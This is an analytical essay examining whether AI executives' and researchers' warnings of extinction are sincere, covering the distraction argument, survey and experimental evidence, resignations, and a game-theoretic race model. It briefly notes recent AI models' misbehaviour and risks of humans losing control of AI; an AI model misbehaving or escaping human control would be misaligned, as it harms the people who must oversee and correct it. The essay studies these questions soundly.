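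Rules can also hurt small companies that are exempt from them. Many build their products on open-weight models from larger developers, which might stop releasing such models because of the rules. However, a start-up that buys access to a tested model may benefit if testing makes the model safer. Lawmakers could also reduce the cost of testing for small companies by paying for it with public money or charging each company in proportion to its revenue. If a frontier company opposed such help for smaller competitors while demanding strict tests, that would be strong evidence of regulatory capture.

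### The distraction argument

Critics have argued since at least 2023 that the warnings distract from present harms. A *Nature* editorial that year told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today"; *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, has since made the case more fully. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry.

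In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York. Scientists had linked smoking to disease, and the government might act. The executives decided to keep asking for more research rather than attack the findings directly, which made the evidence look too weak to justify regulation. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have a new approach, in which they draw attention to a huge future danger so that present harms look small and the companies seem to be the only people who can control the technology. Even the nuclear industry, he writes, always played down the risk of a disaster.

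Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and others called for a pause in AI development to avoid losing control of civilisation. None of the executives who signed the call then paused development. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed. She also praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

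The sequence is suggestive, but other causes could explain it. France and Germany were also pressing for lighter rules at the time, to help their own AI companies. OpenAI had argued against the "high-risk" label in 2022, before either public letter appeared, on the grounds that its models were safe enough. The leading companies' executives had not supported the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so that letter is weak evidence of a strategy on their part. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and suggests that executives simply noticed how well the story worked.

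The supposed strategy also looks odd when compared with that of the tobacco industry. A government will probably leave a product alone if it doubts the product is harmful, but could ban one it believes may kill everyone. Cigarette makers also had a clear reason to deny harms their customers were already suffering, and lawsuits later made public the internal documents that revealed their plans. Kayser-Bril cites no such document from an AI company. However, a company could use both strategies, warning of a distant catastrophe while disputing every present harm. In a 2026 court case about addictive products, Meta's experts were still calling for better evidence.

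*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. One part is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which takes attention from present harms. This requires that investment grew, that the talk caused the growth, and that the growth led people to neglect other problems. The article offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Another part of the argument is that companies steer public discussion towards the future. The article answers that their recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

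OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI told California to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and suggested that states work on "potential bias in hiring, deepfakes" and similar problems. Here OpenAI used present harms to draw lawmakers away from catastrophic ones, the reverse of the strategy Kayser-Bril describes.

Amodei's 2026 proposal gives the critics more support. It would let the government block a model only for the four dangers on his list, which do not include discrimination or deepfakes. If Congress passed that law and then considered AI dealt with, the warnings would have distracted it from those harms. But Amodei's essay also covers job losses and government surveillance, and Congress could pass separate laws on discrimination. A sincere warning can crowd out other subjects as easily as an insincere one.

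### Experiments on distraction

It is easier to test whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

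The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

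Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

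| What participants rated | Scale | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
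| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance. If none were true, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings by 0.28, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, though only one of these increases was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

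The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is what the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the third experiment, a larger sample answered the same question, and the result was a small rise. The published figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a slight distracting effect remains possible, but one as large as in the second experiment looks unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

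The experiments measured opinions shortly after participants read a few headlines. People who read such headlines every day for years might react differently. Participants could also give high ratings to every danger at once, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing or an editor with space for one front-page story has to choose among them.

Nobody has tested those choices in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple version of the claim that warnings distract individuals, but does not show how warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Some institutions have resisted being distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears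 of extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Researchers could count hearings, bills and news stories about each kind of harm before and after prominent warnings. They would need to look at totals as well as shares. If a parliament held ten hearings a year on present harms before the warnings, and twelve on present harms and twelve on extinction afterwards, the share on present harms would fall from 100% to 50% even though they received more attention than before.

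## The evidence that the warnings are sincere

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in an October 2026 essay that executives who invented a fear of extinction to sell software or shape laws would have had no reason to express it before they had software to sell. He calls the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He also argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that some employees have given up a lot of money to speak out. Even if the speakers believe their warnings, the warnings could still advertise the product, as Serazio says, and could still be false.

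### Statements made before the companies existed

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI (2014) published an edited, partly paraphrased 62-page transcript. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that somebody would probably build a powerful AI without understanding it, and that it would destroy the world. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and OpenAI was founded two years later.

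In the transcript that MIRI published, Amodei mostly argues that the institute is too worried, although Alexander presents the conversation as an early warning. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers want an AI to make people happy, and it learns to do so by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because making people smile would already require a detailed understanding of them. He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would misunderstand the world so badly that they would fail before they threatened anyone. He also thought that people could make an AI safer by inspecting its internal workings.

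He still took the danger seriously. He accepted that an AI could in principle pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips, and that keeping a general AI within safe limits would be much harder than building a Mars rover.

The conversation is good evidence that Amodei was thinking about the danger long before he could profit from it. It doesn't support Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. One part of Amodei's position has hardly changed: in January 2026 he was still objecting to people who thought catastrophe followed from first principles. Someone who only said what suited his company would be unlikely to keep such a specific opinion for twelve years. But his alarm and his financial stake have both grown. Recent models' misbehaviour gave him good reason to worry more, but his 2013 remarks can't show how much of his added alarm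 came from that.

By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described its safety team, which consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. The passages Alexander quotes don't mention extinction, though they contain the main idea behind Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026.

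That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO, to avoid a "catastrophic" race. He told *The New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, Amodei's side was arguing for cooperation in private, to a colleague who saw no profit in it, which is better evidence of belief than a public speech.

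The founders of the other companies also expressed fears early. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". By 2014, a year before he helped to found OpenAI, Elon Musk was warning so loudly that Mark Zuckerberg tried to quieten him. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that Sam Altman published his blog post about the threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. But Altman was already running a company that funded start-ups, and by June, when he made his remark about the end of the world, he was setting up OpenAI.

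Even an early fear could later benefit the people who had it, because it attracted founders and employees who shared it, and donors who wanted careful people to build AI. Holden Karnofsky, who called the 2013 meeting, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But these later benefits don't explain why a biophysicist would have faked the fear in 2013.

How long ago someone formed a belief is also a poor guide to whether they still hold it. Altman's 2015 post is good evidence of what he believed in 2015, but anyone who had used it to predict his 2023 remarks would have been wrong, because those remarks were reassuring.

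### Experts outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Alexander quotes him as saying there was a "between 10% and 50% chance" that AI would destroy humanity, while Axios reported his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio began campaigning the same year and said that AI could have a "catastrophic impact".

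Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade until he resigned. Both may gain attention or research money by talking about extinction, but neither needs to sell AI models. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company valued at $3 billion. His stake is a reason to discount his reassurance, just as Amodei's stake is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, but LeCun held the same opinion before he had the company.

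Alexander also cites a survey, because three prize-winners who disagree can't represent a whole field. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2024, by Alexander's account, over half of 1,580 respondents put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 per cent or more. This wording covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Alexander adds that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

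According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. To reduce bias in who replied, the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In all, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. The team asked them about "extremely bad" outcomes in general, giving extinction as an example. At the end of the survey, it asked each person one of three similar questions, chosen at random, about extinction or disempowerment.

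| 2023 question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans fail to control AI | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction | 5% |

A median of 5 per cent means that at least half the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes a passage from the survey paper reporting that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent put the risk of extinction or disempowerment above 10 per cent, depending on the question. An executive who puts the risk at 10 per cent is therefore expressing a common opinion in the field, shared by many researchers who have no AI company to promote.

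The answers are rough, however. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from a failure to control AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way, even though the first possibility is included in the second. Different people answered each version, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the wording clearly mattered.

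Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects other objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to answer after reading the questions, complaining that some told respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that Grace had left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put much of its effort into AI risk.

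The low response rate would matter most if worried researchers were much more likely to reply. In the worst case, where everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk at zero, only about 7 per cent of those invited would have put it at 5 per cent or more. Grace has good reasons to think the truth is far from this worst case. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found the same median, 5 per cent, among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come from committed campaigners.

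That reply also implies that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and Grace agrees that the figures are not reliable forecasts. Their accuracy matters less for judging sincerity, though. The figures make it easier to believe that an executive is honestly afraid, since so many people with much less to gain have a similar fear.

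### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he was especially worried about AI that could improve itself and expected systems that could soon "hack anything".

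Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that he did not think private companies should decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared it would have to cut corners later, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

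Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that one was not clearly on track. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight (finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. VandeHei and Allen quote him as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

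Hubinger's admission is especially hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had little to gain from its head of alignment research saying that the company had no plan for the main danger. Calling AI terrifying may make it sound powerful, but someone hyping the product would more naturally have added that Anthropic knew how to control it.

Both men kept their jobs. They could have done so and still meant what they said if a sincere person could think it better to stay, though some people might take it as a sign that they didn't. Alexander thinks a sincere person could, and has argued against the rule that worried employees should resign at once and alert the public. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees with him. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) writes that outsiders who expect superintelligence soon will naturally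 wonder whether the companies are "some kind of death cult". He is disturbed that the employees believe the warnings and carry on, and does not accuse them of pretending.

The resignation also provoked a backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation promoted many of these accusations. He accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism.

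### What people gave up

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Alexander writes that Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars", but Axios gives no value. The amount depends on whether one counts shares for work he had not yet done. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $4 million and vest evenly over four years. Leaving just before the six-month vesting date would cost the employee the first $500,000. The other $3.5 million would be pay for future work, which anyone gives up by changing jobs. Coxon's first shares would have vested in November, the month Anthropic went public, so even a small part of his grant could have been valuable and soon easy to sell.

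He still has a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI. They might rise in value if his warning made AI look more powerful, or fall if governments acted on it and restricted the companies. He also gained fame, as his post had over 115 million views within about a day. But if he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months and had both the fame and the shares he gave up.

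Daniel Kokotajlo's case is better documented. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. After journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so Kokotajlo apparently lost nothing. This hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he refused to sign.

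| Person | Decision | Gave up or risked | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, 2023 | His job, at 75 | Presumably his vested shares |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI without signing, 2024 | Risked about $2 million | Apparently the shares |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, of unreported value | OpenAI shares |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Spoke out and stayed at Anthropic, 2026 | Risked angering their employer | Their jobs and any shares |

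Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Such people still give up a salary and a central place in the field. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the clearest evidence of sincerity in the group, because someone who did not care about warning the public could have signed and kept the money without any risk.

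### A belief that spreads among friends

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that the employees are sincere. After Hubinger's post, he wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) that it "isn't just marketing hype", but that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". His reason is that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a social and intellectual movement that grew up around blogs by writers such as Yudkowsky.

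The 2013 conversation took place within a small community. Yudkowsky was the movement's most influential writer. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic, and eventually joined the company. Alexander, who defends the warnings as sincere, is another of the movement's best-known writers.

Agreement among ten people is strong evidence if they reached their conclusion separately, but it may count for little more than one opinion if they learned it from the same blogs and discuss it at the same parties. This is the knowledge bias described earlier, in which an honest speaker's experience distorts their view of the facts. Owning shares in the company could add to this bias through motivated reasoning.

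But members of a close community don't always agree. Amodei spent much of the 2013 conversation telling Yudkowsky that he was wrong. Grace's survey also reached thousands of researchers outside the community. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. Karpf's objection therefore explains the insiders' confidence and urgency better than it explains why researchers worry at all.

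It leaves their sincerity untouched, because people usually believe what their friends have persuaded them of.

### Researchers and chief executives

Most of the evidence that people acted against their own or their employer's interests comes from researchers. Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up or risked money, and Hubinger made an admission that could only embarrass his employer. It would be strange if all of them were pretending. This doesn't show that the chief executives are sincere, because they could exploit their researchers' fear without sharing it.

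The best evidence about the executives is what they reportedly say in private, where they have no customers to impress. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Marks's remark about seniority implies that the leaders are more worried than their staff. VandeHei and Allen spoke to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". An employee at a leading company told Lovely about discussing the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and said that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

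If these accounts are right, some executives tone down their fear in public rather than exaggerate it. But the accounts are second-hand, and none names a chief executive. An executive may also have reason to sound worried in private if the company's staff admire concern about extinction.

The case for Amodei's sincerity is the strongest, because his record goes back to 2013 and includes arguments he made to both colleagues and the public. Musk and Altman also spoke early, but Altman's later reassurances make it harder to tell which of his statements reflect his settled opinion. The clearest early statements from DeepMind are Legg's, and they reveal little about what Demis Hassabis believed then or believes now.

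## The companies' reasons for building what they warn against

An executive who sincerely fears AI still has to explain why he is building it. The usual explanation, known as the race argument, is that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. Someone can believe this argument and also profit from it, and neither fact shows whether it is sound.

### The argument in the companies' own words

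Altman used the argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

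The promise follows from the race argument, since a company that wants only careful people to build AGI should be content to let another careful company do it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one to two years away, and in December OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic for customers and investors.

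Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In early 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that they didn't think OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building AI the right way (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. It adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

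Anthropic also hopes to change how its rivals behave, as Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on who builds AI and how, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic would publish its safety methods and show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that competitors would copy its practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

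### What the argument assumes

The race argument has four premises:

- Others will build the technology whether or not this company does.
- This company is more careful than they are.
- Being at the front allows it to do safety research and influence the rules.
- Its entry does not speed up the race much.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if a rival works alone, and 8 per cent if a more careful company enters the race and takes the lead. If nothing else changes, the careful company lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. But its entry may make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. If that adds 5 points, the total is 13 per cent, and the company has made catastrophe more likely even though it is more careful than its rival.

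The table varies the other premises as well. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the lead and nothing else changes | 12% | 8% |
| It takes the lead, but everyone hurries | 12% | 13% |
| It has only an even chance of leading | 12% | 10% |
| It has an even chance of leading, and its example cuts the rival's risk to 10% | 12% | 9% |
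| It takes the lead, but the rival had only a 60% chance of building the AI without it | 7.2% | 8% |

These figures leave out the benefits of AI. Someone who expects it to cure most major diseases, as Amodei does, might accept a somewhat higher risk to have it sooner.

It is now hard to dispute that others will build advanced AI. Chinese companies' models are, by some measures, as capable as American ones, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This was less certain when OpenAI and Anthropic began. Amodei told CFR that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. One more company makes a big difference in a field that small.

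Amodei gave CFR several examples of Anthropic's caution. It paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value. It was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules that tighten as models become more capable. Rivals followed within months, though Anthropic has since changed its own policy. Anthropic also delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, which started the race. The delay is fairly good evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic may have lost the early lead in chatbots because of it. It also supports the premise that one company can't prevent a race by holding back.

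The premise about speed is the weakest. Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" between leading the race and slowing it, because a leader can pull others towards safety more strongly, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could get some of the benefit from slightly further back. The problem has grown since the summer of 2026. Amodei says AI began advancing drastically faster then because AI systems were helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic.

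### A model of the race

Competitors may neglect safety even when all of them fear a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

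A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader takes precautions of s, the runner-up can win only by taking slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will therefore stay behind as long as

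(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, but would lose the race by taking more. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its precautions, and the risk drops to 40 per cent. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1 while the enmity stays at 0.5, the risk rises to 80 per cent.

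Extra competitors reduce caution because they make a large lead less likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The average risk of disaster is then:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes a single winner, no government and no agreements between teams. Armstrong and his colleagues were also surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about everyone's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 per cent if neither team knows even its own capability, and 67 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

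In this model, a careful company can make the race safer if it gains a wide lead, but makes it more dangerous if it only catches up with the leader. A company already ahead can also use some of its lead to work on safety without losing the race. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival would help too, if OpenAI kept it, because the race would have one fewer competitor.

### Objections and replies

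Every competitor can make the same argument, and several have. Altman co-founded OpenAI because he did not want Google to be first. Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders. Musk, who had also helped found OpenAI, said when he launched xAI in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well.

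The companies can't all be the most careful. One of them may be, and the argument would then be sound for that company, but outsiders can't find out which one it is by asking the companies.

Another objection is that the claim that others will build AI anyway is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose each of five companies would stop if the other four did. All five may still carry on, each correctly saying that the others haven't stopped. The companies can answer that if one of them quit alone, the other four would keep racing. That is a reasonable defence for not quitting alone, but it doesn't excuse a company that fails to seek an agreement.

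The argument also supports the profitable course, which makes motivated reasoning a concern. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Anyone can confirm without trusting Amodei that Anthropic has competitors in Google and the Chinese laboratories. However, a company's claims to be unusually careful and to add little to the pace of AI development are much harder to check, and those are the claims that self-interest is most likely to distort.

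### The proposal to slow down together

If competition makes companies careless, they could agree to slow down together. This idea predates September 2026. In 2017, Amodei hoped that laboratories would cooperate, and 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the US government in July 2026 to develop ways of pacing AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

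Amodei opposed a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Slowing down to study those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

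He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its restrictions on chip exports to China. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe.

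Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators can check what a company does, but they don't slow development. The proposed slowdown depended on other companies and governments, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By the standard of costly signals, the proposal is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. A company that believed the race argument would want everyone to slow down together, but so might a company that only wanted to protect its lead. Slowing down alone by as much as its lead allowed would have been stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

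Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He thought development should be slower than it could be, but not stop. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, he wanted companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation. He also accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

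### Reactions from Washington, Beijing and critics

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Stanciuc reports that Trump told journalists at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States should keep its lead over China. He conceded that "guardrails" were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Trump was making the companies' own race argument, but without their premise about carefulness. Amodei had already made part of that argument when he wrote that everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI.

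China's government objected to that part of the essay. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Under the race model, Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to widen America's lead. A wider lead would give the United States more room for caution, but China has little reason to help create one.

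Critics at home disagreed with Amodei for different reasons. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, suggested that he must be "the most annoying CEO in the country". Karpf agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He argued that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Others saw Amodei's proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture.

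The companies also faced a legal problem. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which is why Amodei had asked for a government waiver. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They argued that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

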